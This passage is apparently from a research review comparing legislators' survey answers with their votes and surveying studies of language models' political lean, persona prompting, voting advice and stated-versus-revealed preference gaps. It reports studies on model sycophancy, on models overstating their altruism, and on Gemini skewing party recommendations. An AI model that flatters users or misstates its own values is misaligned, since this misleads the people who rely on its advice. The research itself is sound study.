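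Moskowitz and colleagues conclude that the answers reflect genuine beliefs. However, a candidate who followed public opinion would have changed position on the same occasions, and the researchers accept that constituents' views probably influence answers as well as votes. Their case for the questionnaire holds even if the answers are insincere, because everyone answers the same question each time. This makes answers from different years comparable, which votes seldom are. A question's meaning can still change when the law does, so the researchers dropped questions on capital gains and estate taxes after Congress cut both.

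### What legislators learn before they vote

A candidate's honest answer can contradict a later honest vote because the two decisions rest on different information. In *On the Meaning of Survey Reports of Roll-Call "Votes"*, Hill and Huber (2019) tested how much information matters in three experiments, asking more than 9,000 members of the public how they would vote on bills that Congress had considered. Some bills concerned familiar disputes, such as ending public funding for Planned Parenthood, a provider of abortions and other health care. Others were obscure, such as a rule requiring financial advisers to act in their clients' interests.

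Some respondents, chosen at random, also received a fact that any legislator would have had at the time of the vote:

- how many Democrats and how many Republicans had voted for the bill
- the total number of votes for and against, without the parties
- the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of what the bill would do to the federal budget.

All three changed how people said they would vote. With the added information, respondents took less centrist positions and agreed more often with legislators from the party they preferred. Studies that compare the public's answers with legislators' votes tend to find that legislators are far more extreme than their own supporters. Hill and Huber argue that some of this difference comes from asking people about bills they know little about.

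Two other results suggest that the first result wasn't only due to people copying their party once they learned its position. The budget estimate changed answers too, although it carried no party label. Information about the parties' votes also had less effect on people who felt confident judging policy in the relevant area, so respondents seem to have used it partly as a substitute for knowledge they lacked.

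Most candidates know more about policy than the public does. But a first-time candidate filling in a long questionnaire in the middle of a campaign is in some ways closer to Hill and Huber's respondents than to a legislator, because the candidate hasn't seen the bill's text, cost, amendments or list of supporters. If candidates react to this information as the public did, their votes will move towards their party's position after the election. That would produce some of the party effect found in Switzerland without any pressure from party leaders.

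A candidate's survey answer and vote can differ simply because the question and the bill are worded differently. Matsusaka points out that opinion surveys usually ask about the idea behind a law, while a vote is on its exact wording. Early polls on American ballot measures don't reliably predict the result, even though the public both answers the poll and casts the vote. Voters in a secret ballot have nobody to deceive and no party leader who can punish them, yet many seem to change their minds between the poll and the vote.

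## Testing language models against party answers and against parliamentary votes

Researchers can check how a chatbot portrays a party's positions against what the party told voters or against how it voted. Dutch governing parties' answers and votes agreed only about half the time, so a model that does well on one record may do badly on the other. In many published tests, researchers simply ask a model for its own answers, without naming a party, and see which party those answers most resemble. This shows which way the model leans by default, but not whether it can represent other views on request.

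### Party answers in Germany

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) uses 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements, 38 from each of ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023. In total, 67 parties had answered with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". The researchers put every statement to six commercial models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, ten times in German with the same three options.

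They scored the answers as the Wahl-O-Mat does. A model earns one point for giving the party's answer, nothing for the opposite answer, and half a point if only one of the two is neutral. Refusals counted as neutral. A model that refused every question would therefore score at least 50% with every party, and one that tossed a coin between "agree" and "disagree" would average 50%. These are the scores for the newer model from each company:

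| Party | GPT-4o | Command R+ | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 73.5% | 65.9% | 64.7% |
| SPD, centre-left | 70.4% | 68.1% | 61.7% |
| The Left | 67.3% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| FDP, liberal | 50.7% | 56.4% | 52.8% |
| CDU/CSU, conservative | 50.3% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| AfD, right-wing | 36.7% | 41.3% | 41.8% |

All six models were closest to the Greens or the SPD and furthest from the AfD. GPT-4o's answers matched those of the CDU/CSU no more often than chance would predict, and they opposed the AfD's more than half the time. The OpenAI and Cohere models leaned further left than their predecessors. Claude's scores were nearer to 50%, which could mean that its answers were more moderate or that it refused more often.

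These models are now old, but *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) also reports a lean to the left on the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election. The tested models' answers matched those of left-wing parties more than 75% of the time on average.

### Answering as a party leader

For pluralistic alignment, it matters more whether a model can leave its default position when someone asks it to. Batzner and colleagues tested this with persona prompts, which describe a person to the model before it answers. They used the leaders of the six parliamentary groups and gave each one's name, party, gender, year of birth and education. One version introduced the leader as the user ("I am Friedrich Merz"), and the other assigned the role to the model ("You are Friedrich Merz"). The table shows how well GPT-3.5's answers matched those of the leader's own party:

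| Leader's party | No persona | "I am" | "You are" | Closest party under "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% | Greens |
| SPD | 61.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% | Greens |
| The Left | 58.8% | 69.2% | 65.4% | Greens |
| CDU/CSU | 54.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% | CDU/CSU |
| FDP | 53.3% | 62.0% | 61.0% | FDP |
| AfD | 43.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% | CDU/CSU |

Every persona moved the answers towards the persona's own party, by about nine percentage points on average, but none came close to 100% agreement. When GPT-3.5 answered as Alice Weidel of the AfD, its answers sounded more like those of a Christian Democrat or a Liberal. A voter who used it to learn about the AfD's positions would have been given a much milder version of them.

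Part of the problem may be that the models lack information about the parties' positions. In the published version of the study, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that models had limited ability to state parties' actual positions, particularly those of centrist parties. Training on the parties' own answers might supply that information, which a persona prompt can't do.

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether the models were sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. They expected the "You are" prompt to change the model's position fully and the "I am" prompt to change it only partially, with the model keeping some of its default views while adapting to the user. The two prompts had almost the same average effect. The researchers concluded that the models were adjusting to the context they had been given, and that this should not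 be called sycophancy.

The two prompts had different effects for some parties, which the averages don't show. "You are" moved the model 4.4 points further towards the CDU/CSU than "I am" did, and 3.8 points less towards The Left. Scores varied by only about one point between repeated runs, so these gaps are probably not random, though nobody has explained them. The experiment also can't rule out sycophancy, because a statement such as "Air traffic is to be taxed more" has no correct answer for a sycophantic model to abandon, and the prompt doesn't make clear whether the model should give its own opinion or the user's.

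### Reliability, yes-saying and majority answers

A model's answer to a political statement may reflect the wording more than any position. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) therefore tested six models on many versions of 239 statements from voting advice sites in seven countries. They paraphrased each statement, negated it, reversed its meaning and swapped the order of the answer options, and they sampled 30 responses to every prompt. They judged a model's politics only by the statements on which it passed all of these tests.

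The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, handled paraphrases as consistently as a group of students did. All the models had trouble with negation. Someone who agrees with a statement should reject its negation, so perfectly consistent answers would give a Cohen's kappa of −1 between the two sets. The students reached −0.69 and the best models −0.36. GermanPartiesQA used one wording per statement, so the small variation between its repeated runs doesn't show that the answers would stay the same if the wording changed.

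Ceron and colleagues also checked how a model that agreed with every statement would score. It would look left of centre without having any political content, because left-wing and centrist parties had agreed more often than right-wing ones. The researchers therefore analysed agreement and disagreement separately. The models were still closest to left-wing parties on the statements they rejected, so a tendency to agree does not fully explain their lean. The lean also varied by issue. The larger models favoured a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but they also favoured law and order and took no clear side on migration.

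Ceron and colleagues compared models with parties using one answer per party to each question. Most parties had supplied their own answers, but in Hungary experts had assigned them. In Switzerland candidates answer individually, so the researchers used the majority answer among each party's candidates. With 4,983 candidates and 60 questions, this reduced up to 299,000 answers to 60 per party.

The majority answer hides how divided a party is. If 95 of 100 candidates in one party support a proposal and 55 of 100 in another do, the data record "agree" for both. A model that always answers "agree" for the second party gets a perfect score, although it misrepresents 45 of the 100 candidates. A model that reproduced the split, answering "agree" 55% of the time, would match the recorded answer only 55% of the time and so score lower, although it is better at distributional pluralism.

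The researchers also merged "rather yes" with "yes" and "rather no" with "no". They checked that this barely changes the distances between parties (the correlation with the full scale is 0.94 for Switzerland), which is enough for their purpose. But it removes preference strength, which is the best clue available before an election to whether a Swiss candidate's answer will last.

### Voting advice from Gemini

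Some voters may skip the questionnaire and ask a chatbot which party suits them. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) simulated this with 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and answered a survey afterwards. They gave their positions on three issues (taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus growth) on a scale from 1 to 11, and rated how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without the voters' age, education or party, and asked which party each person should vote for.

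They measured the agreement between a voter and a party as

agreement = −(w₁·|x₁ − z₁| + w₂·|x₂ − z₂| + w₃·|x₃ − z₃|),

where *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* the party's position and *w* the issue's importance to the voter. Zero is perfect agreement. The party positions came from a survey of political scientists, so this test relies on neither the parties' own answers nor their votes.

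For just over half of the voters, Gemini recommended a party that agreed with them more than the one they had chosen. It recommended the same party for about a third, and one that agreed with them less for about 12%. The average improvement equals moving about 1.5 points closer to a party on an issue of the highest importance. Improvement was likely, because people choose parties for many reasons and Gemini was given only the three issues that went into the score. Gemini found the best party by the formula for just under 70% of voters, which is a harder test.

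The voters with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most, and the least educated gained 32% more than the most educated. These groups are also the least likely to use a voting advice site.

Gemini recommended some parties too often and others too rarely. It recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, while the formula would have recommended it to 19% and just under 15% had actually voted for it. Die Linke (The Left) received under 2% of Gemini's recommendations, compared with 5% under the formula. Gemini also rarely recommended the BSW, a small party that is hard to place on the left–right scale. Most of the wrong recommendations were still for a party on the correct side of the left–right divide. The additional AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the formula would have matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and most of the recommendations that Die Linke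 lost went to the SPD.

This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the German tests of models' own opinions, in which the AfD always came last. The tests used different models, but together they suggest that a model's default leaning poorly predicts how it will treat parties when advising someone else.

Atkinson and Saproza offer several possible explanations. Gemini's training data may have contained more text about the AfD than about smaller parties, or Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. It may also follow a directional rule, which favours a party that takes the voter's side strongly over one that is closer to the voter's position. For a voter at 8 on immigration, where 11 is the most restrictive position, the formula picks a party at 7 over one at 11, while a directional rule picks the one at 11. But a directional rule can't be the whole explanation,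 because it should also have sent some left-wing voters to Die Linke, and Gemini did the opposite.

Real conversations will differ from this experiment. Few users describe their politics as three numbers with weights, and many will have a chat history that influences the answer.

### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four open models vote as each of 710 members on 47 important roll-call votes from 2024. They compared the models' votes with the members' 27,770 actual decisions.

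The prompt described the member either by name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group, or with a summary of the member's Wikipedia article. To explain the proposal, the researchers included the speeches that the groups' representatives had made in the debate before the vote, in shuffled order and without the names of speakers, groups and parties. The model then chose "for", "against" or "abstention", in some versions after writing out its reasoning.

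About 77% of the real votes were "for", so plain accuracy would flatter a model that approves everything. Kreutner and colleagues used the weighted F1 score instead. For each option, precision (P) is the share of the model's predictions of that option that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real votes for that option that the model predicts. The two combine as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and the overall score averages the three options, weighted by how common each is. Always predicting "for" gives a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 0.87 for that option and zero for the others. The weighted score is then 0.77 × 0.87, or 0.67.

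The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.793 using the list of attributes and written reasoning:

| Group | Always "for" | Llama with personas | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.711 | 0.190 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.768 | 0.867 | 0.099 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.909 | 0.924 | 0.015 |
| Renew, liberal | 0.901 | 0.900 | −0.001 |
| European People's Party, centre-right | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.042 |
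| Conservatives and Reformists, right | 0.283 | 0.592 | 0.309 |
| Identity and Democracy, far right | 0.135 | 0.529 | 0.394 |
| All members | 0.666 | 0.793 | 0.127 |

Kreutner and colleagues emphasise that the model was most accurate for centre-left and liberal members and least accurate for those at the edges of the political spectrum. But for the Socialists and the liberals, the model with personas was barely more accurate than a program that always predicts "for". The personas improved on that baseline most on the right, where the model still made many mistakes, such as expecting the Conservatives and Reformists to support several environmental laws that they opposed.

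The model also predicted each group's majority position on each proposal and was right 86% of the time. It never predicted that a group would mostly abstain, which Identity and Democracy often did. Leaving out those cases raises the figure to 90%.

Most of the useful information about a member came from the party label. In a test with the smaller Llama model, the name alone gave a score of 0.681. Adding the national party raised it to 0.722, and everything else raised it only to 0.728. Simulated members of the same national party voted together slightly more often than real ones did.

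The speeches mattered too. They are stated positions, but politicians made them just before the vote, with the final text in front of them. Kreutner and colleagues trained a small language model to judge whether a representative's speech was favourable, and assumed that the whole group would vote accordingly. This method scored 0.762, achieving about three-quarters of the personas' improvement over always predicting "for". A party's statement on the day of the vote is thus a good guide to how its members will vote, and much more up to date than a questionnaire answer given years earlier.

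The researchers then replaced the speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite side. Votes changed far more often for personas at both ends of the spectrum than for centrist ones. A position seems easier to change when it is far from the model's default, although differences in style between the real and invented speeches may have contributed to the changes.

Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama because Meta gives a training cut-off before January 2024, when the first of the 47 votes took place, so the results should not have been in its training data. They could not verify the cut-off, and the makers of Qwen, the other model family they tested, have not published one. Earlier votes on similar proposals may have been in the training data. Llama had certainly learned about some of the politicians, since it gave the correct European group for 150 of 653 members from their names alone.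 The experiment is therefore a fair test of predicting new votes by known politicians, if the stated cut-off is right.

Kreutner and colleagues report that a similar system for the US Congress, Li and colleagues' Political Actor Agent, has outperformed earlier methods. But votes in Congress are easier to predict, because party label alone correctly classifies most of them.

### Benchmarks built on voting records

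Voting records can also show a model's own leaning, and they offer far more material than a questionnaire. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* covers 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish initiatives. The prompt told the model to vote for or against the text and named no party. In all three countries, the models (mostly small ones, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini) agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the far right. Rewording the prompt for the Dutch and Norwegian motions did not change this pattern.

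This agrees with the questionnaire studies, but two problems with parliamentary votes make it hard to interpret. One is the models' tendency to say yes, which Ceron and colleagues controlled for. Without a persona, the larger Llama model in the European Parliament study voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. Kreutner and colleagues took this as a sign of a left-of-centre bias because the model's votes best matched those of the Socialists and the liberals, but a program that always votes "for" would match the same two groups. When the speeches argued the opposite side, the model voted for 32 proposals. The main results of the three-country study don't include a comparison with an always-"for" program, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the same tendency.

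The other is the division between government and opposition. The Dutch motions date from 2022 to 2024, and the parties named in the study as closest to the models (the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour and DENK) were all in opposition. Governing parties tend to reject opposition motions, which lowers their agreement with any model that supports those motions. Ideology also matters, because the far-right PVV and FvD were in opposition for most of the period too, yet agreed with the models least.

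The researchers also used the votes to place each model on the economic and cultural scales on which experts had already rated the parties. The Dutch result doesn't fit their general conclusion that models are culturally progressive. The progressive Dutch parties score around 1 or 2 on the cultural scale, while the models score 5 or 6, near the Christian parties.

A further experiment attributed the same motion to different parties. If a model supports 60% of motions when no party is named and 45% when the prompt attributes them to the PVV, its bias for the PVV is −15 points. Support fell most consistently when motions were attributed to right-wing parties, including mainstream ones such as the Dutch VVD and the Spanish PP. This may be more serious for a pluralistic system than a general political lean, because a model with this bias could treat the same idea differently in a debate summary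 depending on who proposed it.

Many of these votes took place before the models' training ended, and the records are public, so they may be in the training data. This matters little when a model gives its own opinion, because a memorized VVD vote doesn't determine the model's own answer. But it would be a serious problem if someone reused the motions to test personas, because a model could score well by reproducing memorized votes.

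### The same models on survey questions and on bills

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, come closest to using both yardsticks. They tested 43 models, including several from 2026 that they added in a later revision, on three kinds of material from the United States:

- 1,221 bills on which 1,327 members of Congress had voted since 2007
- 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters
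- 1,749 Supreme Court cases.

The researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a member of the House, a voter or a judge. They then placed models and people on the same scale, using ideal points for the bills and a similar statistical summary for the survey.

On the bills, most models landed between the two parties. On the survey, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal ones were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Some models also changed places. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills and among the most liberal on the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE moved in the opposite direction. Someone who wanted a politically moderate model would choose differently depending on which test they consulted. (The bills also produced a second scale, for civil rights. The account of it is contradictory, because it describes the upper end as conservative,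 places most models above the Republicans and calls them liberal.)

Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that models answer survey questions consistently but take mixed positions on bills, because the text of a bill rarely shows which side is conservative. They measure consistency by variance. If a model takes one side on a share *p* of the items, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 for perfect consistency and 1 for an even split.

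| Material | Variance | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| Models on survey questions | 0.60 | 82 to 18 |
| Models on bills | 0.66 | 79 to 21 |
| Models on Supreme Court cases | 0.99 | 55 to 45 |
| Members of Congress on bills | 0.19 | 95 to 5 |

The paper describes the models as split roughly 50/50 on both bills and court cases. This is wrong for bills, where the figure of 0.66 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, so the models are almost as consistent on bills as on the survey. The models are much less partisan than members of Congress, but they don't vote at random.

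The difference between the two placements therefore needs another explanation. The survey and the bills cover different issues, and the model plays a voter in one and a legislator in the other. The survey questions are also about policies in general terms, while a bill combines several provisions. Hill and Huber showed that people answer differently once they learn more about a bill. An experiment that kept the issue and the role the same would show how much each matters.

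Even this study doesn't test whether a model can represent someone else, because its prompts never name a party. A brief search found no study that has a model speak for particular parties and scores it against both their questionnaire answers and their votes.

Much of the material for a test against both party answers and votes already exists. Ceron and colleagues' data include Dutch parties' answers to 30 StemWijzer statements, and the Dutch voting benchmark covers 2022 to 2024. Researchers would need to find motions that closely match the statements, ideally with votes from after the model's training cut-off. They would also need to account for the gap between the parties' stated positions and their votes, which was much wider for governing parties than for the opposition in the older Dutch data.

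## When a model's stated positions and its choices differ

A model that has learned to give a party's answers perfectly may still not follow them when a developer uses it to rank amendments, divide a budget or help someone choose between two bills. That would add a second gap to the one between politicians' answers and their votes. Suppose a member's votes match 85% of their answers, and the model's choices match 85% of the answers it has learned. If every issue has two sides and the mismatches are unrelated, the model's choices will match the member's votes only about 75% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15).

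Researchers look for this gap by asking a model for a general position and then giving it a specific choice. They call the preference shown by the choice a revealed preference, the economists' term for a preference inferred from what people choose rather than what they say. In most of these tests, the choice is itself an answer to a question about an imagined situation.

### General principles and concrete scenarios

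In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions on morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other subjects, each with two principles for the model to choose between. They worded each question 11 ways and took the principle a model chose more than half the time as its stated preference. They then presented 124 short scenarios, about five per question, in which each option represents one of the two principles.

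In one set of prompts, the general question is whether employees should be paid according to how much they contribute, and GPT-4.1 answered yes to 10 of the 11 versions. In one scenario, a colleague has contributed 5% less than others but insists on an equal bonus, and the model has to choose whether his reason is that performance is hard to measure or that he wants to maximise his pay. GPT-4.1 chose maximising his pay. Another scenario is identical except that "you" contributed 5% less and insist on the equal bonus. This time GPT-4.1 chose the difficulty of measuring performance, which Gu and colleagues count as a deviation from its stated principle.

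The model did judge the same behaviour differently depending on whose it was. But both scenarios are about why someone wants bonuses shared equally, not how a company should share them, and a supporter of pay by contribution could give either reason without contradiction. An example about a self-driving car has a similar problem. In answer to a general question, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five. It then chose to swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people. The paper counts the refusal as a deviation, although the general question mentioned only one life.

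To measure the shift, let *p* be the share of general answers that favour the model's stated principle and *q* the share of scenario choices that do. The absolute deviation is

D = |q − p|.

In the paper's own invented example, a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 general answers (0.82) and follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios (0.50), so D is 0.32. The researchers also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two sets of shares as

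KL = q · log(q / p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / (1 − p)),

with logarithms to base 10. It is zero when the shares are identical and about 0.11 in the example.

| Subject | GPT-4.1, absolute deviation | Gemini 2.0 Flash, absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Reciprocity | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Other | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| All 23 questions | 0.37 | 0.36 |

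A deviation of 0.37 is large. For example, a model could endorse a principle 90% of the time and follow it 53% of the time. The figures for single subjects are rough because each question has about five scenarios, so one different choice moves a question's share by about 0.2.

The average KL divergence was higher for GPT-4.1 (0.70) than for Gemini (0.42). Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper changes in GPT's internal reasoning, but they calculated both measures from the same choices, and neither shows what happens inside a model. KL also depends heavily on a small constant that the researchers added to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero when a model always endorses a principle and never follows it. They used 0.001, which caps the result at about 3. Adding 0.0001 would have raised the cap to 4.

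The study also tested a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but left it out of the comparison. The model took sides in the scenarios, but it gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions in most categories, despite the instruction to choose. The method therefore found no stated preference to compare with its choices.

### What happens when models may stay neutral

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how much the measured gap depends on the answer options. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which an earlier team had drawn from the principles Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

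For the stated ranking, the models compared the values two at a time, with the question worded five ways. For the revealed ranking, they faced 3,000 dilemmas, such as what an AI system monitoring a clinical trial should do. Another language model had listed the values behind each action. For example, reporting a lie might support truthfulness, while letting the lie continue in order to save a life might support protection and care. When a model chose an action, every value behind it scored a win, and every value behind the other action scored a loss. The researchers turned these results into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

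They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of values (16) and *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Reversed rankings give −1. The result depended on where the researchers added the options "equal" and "it depends":

| General question | Dilemma | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
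| May stay neutral | Must choose | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

A value's two ranks typically differ by about six places out of 16 when the correlation is 0.2, and by three or four when it is 0.7.

A model that must choose between two values it treats as equal will still pick one, perhaps because of the wording, and that answer counts as much as a firm one. If the model can answer "equal" instead, the remaining comparisons are mostly firm, and they predict its choices better. Similarly, Swiss candidates' full answers predicted their votes better than their weak answers did.

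The drawback of this improvement is that neutral replies made up between 48% and 100% of the answers to the general questions, so the stated ranking for some models rests on few comparisons. The low correlations in the last row reflect models declining to act more than acting against their stated values. When neutrality was also available in the dilemmas, many models chose it so often that too few decisions remained to rank their values properly. For the same model, a researcher could report a large gap, a small gap or no measurable gap, depending on the answer options.

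More capable models may have smaller gaps between their stated positions and their choices. Among 16 models with a published capability score, capability correlated with agreement at 0.58 when only the general questions allowed a neutral answer, but the other two set-ups showed no reliable relationship.

Mahajan and colleagues also instructed each model to follow its own stated ranking by choosing the action backed by the highest-ranked value. Agreement improved modestly for a few small models but fell for many others, including the Claude models. Even a model that followed the rule perfectly might not have reached a correlation of 1, because the rule uses only the top value on each side while the scoring credits all of them. The result is still discouraging for steerable pluralism, which often relies on a list of priorities in the prompt. Earlier work they cite found that such instructions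 improved alignment by about 23% with three values and 4% with six.

### Values and actions in different countries

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on 56 values in 132 settings (11 topics, including politics, in each of 12 countries). Each model first rated how much it agreed with a value in a given setting. In a separate task, it chose between two machine-written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

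In one example set in German politics, the model clearly contradicted itself by disagreeing with the value "social power" but choosing to interrupt people and dominate political debates. In another, set in American religious life, the model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticise members of its own group when it disagreed with them. Many loyal people do this, so the mismatch depends on how the researchers labelled the action.

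The models' statements and actions differed in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 comparisons, depending on the model. The agreement rate of 81% to 86% is close to that of Swiss politicians, but many matches would be expected by chance because the models agreed with most values. If 75% of the statements and 75% of the actions favour the value, and the two are unrelated, they will still match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

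Shen and colleagues therefore relied on the F1 score for the less common "disagree" answers. It ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, while random answers would score about 0.3. GPT-3.5 scored so low because in 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, it disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

Several models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, were less consistent in African and Asian settings than in European and North American ones. A pluralistic system with this weakness would represent some groups less reliably than others, even if it described them all accurately.

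### Three explanations

A gap can have at least three causes, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What researchers should then find |
|---|---|
| The model has no stable position | Answers change with the wording, and mismatches go in both directions |
| The question and the scenario measure different things | The gap closes when both concern the same trade-off |
| Training shaped statements more than choices | Training or a persona prompt moves statements but leaves choices much as they were |

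Unstable positions explain only part of the gap. Agreement rose in *Mind the Gap* once models could leave out their weak preferences, but models' choices are often quite regular. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, including political policies. A single ranking of the outcomes for each model correctly predicted 94% of further choices, and 92% of those about policies.

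These stable preferences had no effect on the quality of the models' work. Zhou and Ackerman asked models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing the promised outcome. They chose the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers urged a model to do well, its work won 77% of the time. The models hadn't said they would work harder for outcomes they preferred, so the result doesn't contradict a stated position. But it shows that a consistent ranking in one kind of task may not carry over to another.

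Mismatches also tend to go in one direction. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) found that 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average but behaved altruistically in 65.6% of choices. Three-quarters of the models overstated their altruism, whereas instability alone should produce understatements as often as overstatements. The size of the gap is less meaningful than its direction, because self-ratings and shares of choices are measured in different units.

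Many of the examples in *Alignment Revisited* fit the idea that questions and scenarios measure different things, but two other studies matched the two more closely and still found a gap. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025) paired each question about a model's words, such as its opinions, with one about the corresponding action, and found widespread inconsistency. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how much weight they gave to avoiding each of three outcomes in medical diagnosis: missing an illness, diagnosing one that isn't there, and deferring the decision. They then gave the models cases to decide. Depending on the model, the stated weights implied the decision it made in 24% to 58% of cases, while weights estimated from the decisions did so in 61% to 82%.

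The estimated weights had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the decisions. But the lowest figure for the stated weights, 24% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, is worse than guessing among the three options. The stated weights and the decisions concerned the same trade-off, so a difference in subject can't explain the gap. The difference in format might explain it, because putting a number on a trade-off is harder than deciding a case.

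In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), language models chose between two options and named the factor that mattered most. In the policy version, the factors were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. A statistical model fitted to earlier decisions predicted 83% of the policy choices, but the factor it identified as decisive matched the one the language model named in only 70% of cases. Models trained on candidates' comments learn to give reasons as well as positions, and these reasons may be no better a guide to what drives the models' choices than the factors named in this study.

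Behaviour in one setting can nevertheless predict behaviour in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated models' preferences from 15 standard tests, most of them from behavioural economics, and from three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. The tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a statistical model fitted to one game helped to predict the others. This favours the view that the tests and the games measure different things over the view that the models have no stable preferences, since without stable preferences one game would not predict another.

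Evidence that training shapes statements more than choices comes mainly from *The Personality Illusion* by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025). Fine-tuned models' answers to personality questionnaires varied about 40% less than those of models with only pre-training. Yet the answers predicted behaviour poorly in tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers told a model to be agreeable, its self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but it was no more likely to give in to a user who disagreed with it.

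The training explanation predicts this result for persona prompts. But Han and colleagues measured behaviour only in fine-tuned models, so they can't show that fine-tuning created or widened the gap. They also assumed that an agreeable model should behave like an agreeable person.

Training on text can also change a model's choices. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) told models that they were ordinary people talking with a counsellor and trained them on reactions that reflected a particular belief. The belief persisted without the counsellor, at 44% to 88% of its original strength, and also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. Stating the belief in the prompt reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Perhaps reactions to events teach a model more about how to act than answers to direct questions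 do. Candidates' comments fall somewhere between the two, and nobody knows which they resemble more in their effect.

Together, these experiments rule out instability as the whole explanation. They rarely distinguish between the other two explanations, because doing so requires testing a model on the same questions and choices before and after training.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models 3,000 scenarios based on requests for advice on Reddit. The values behind the models' choices were almost identical, with correlations between models close to 1, while 55 human participants differed widely. The correlation between stated values and the values behind choices was only 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people. This matters for pluralism because, if training on party answers changes only what models state, a developer could end up with ten party models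 that express ten different positions but make the same choices.

Asking a model to think first doesn't reliably narrow the gap between its stated positions and its choices. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that the gap persisted across 4,941 scenarios even when models reasoned explicitly about their values. Checking and rewriting the finished text narrowed it more than intervening in the reasoning did.

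### Real tasks and political training

In nearly all of these studies, models choose between imagined scenarios, so their choices have no consequences for them, a weakness that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had each of 20 models carry out the tasks it chose. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The difference was 310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A model speaking for an unpopular party would often have to give unwelcome answers. However, the study didn't ask the models beforehand what they would prefer, so it didn't measure whether their choices differed from their stated preferences.

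Most of the models in these studies were also general-purpose ones responding as themselves or as simple personas. No published study appears to have trained a model on political questionnaires and then tested whether it acts on the positions it learned. The Swiss studies by Berdoz and colleagues and by Haller and colleagues test models only against politicians' answers.

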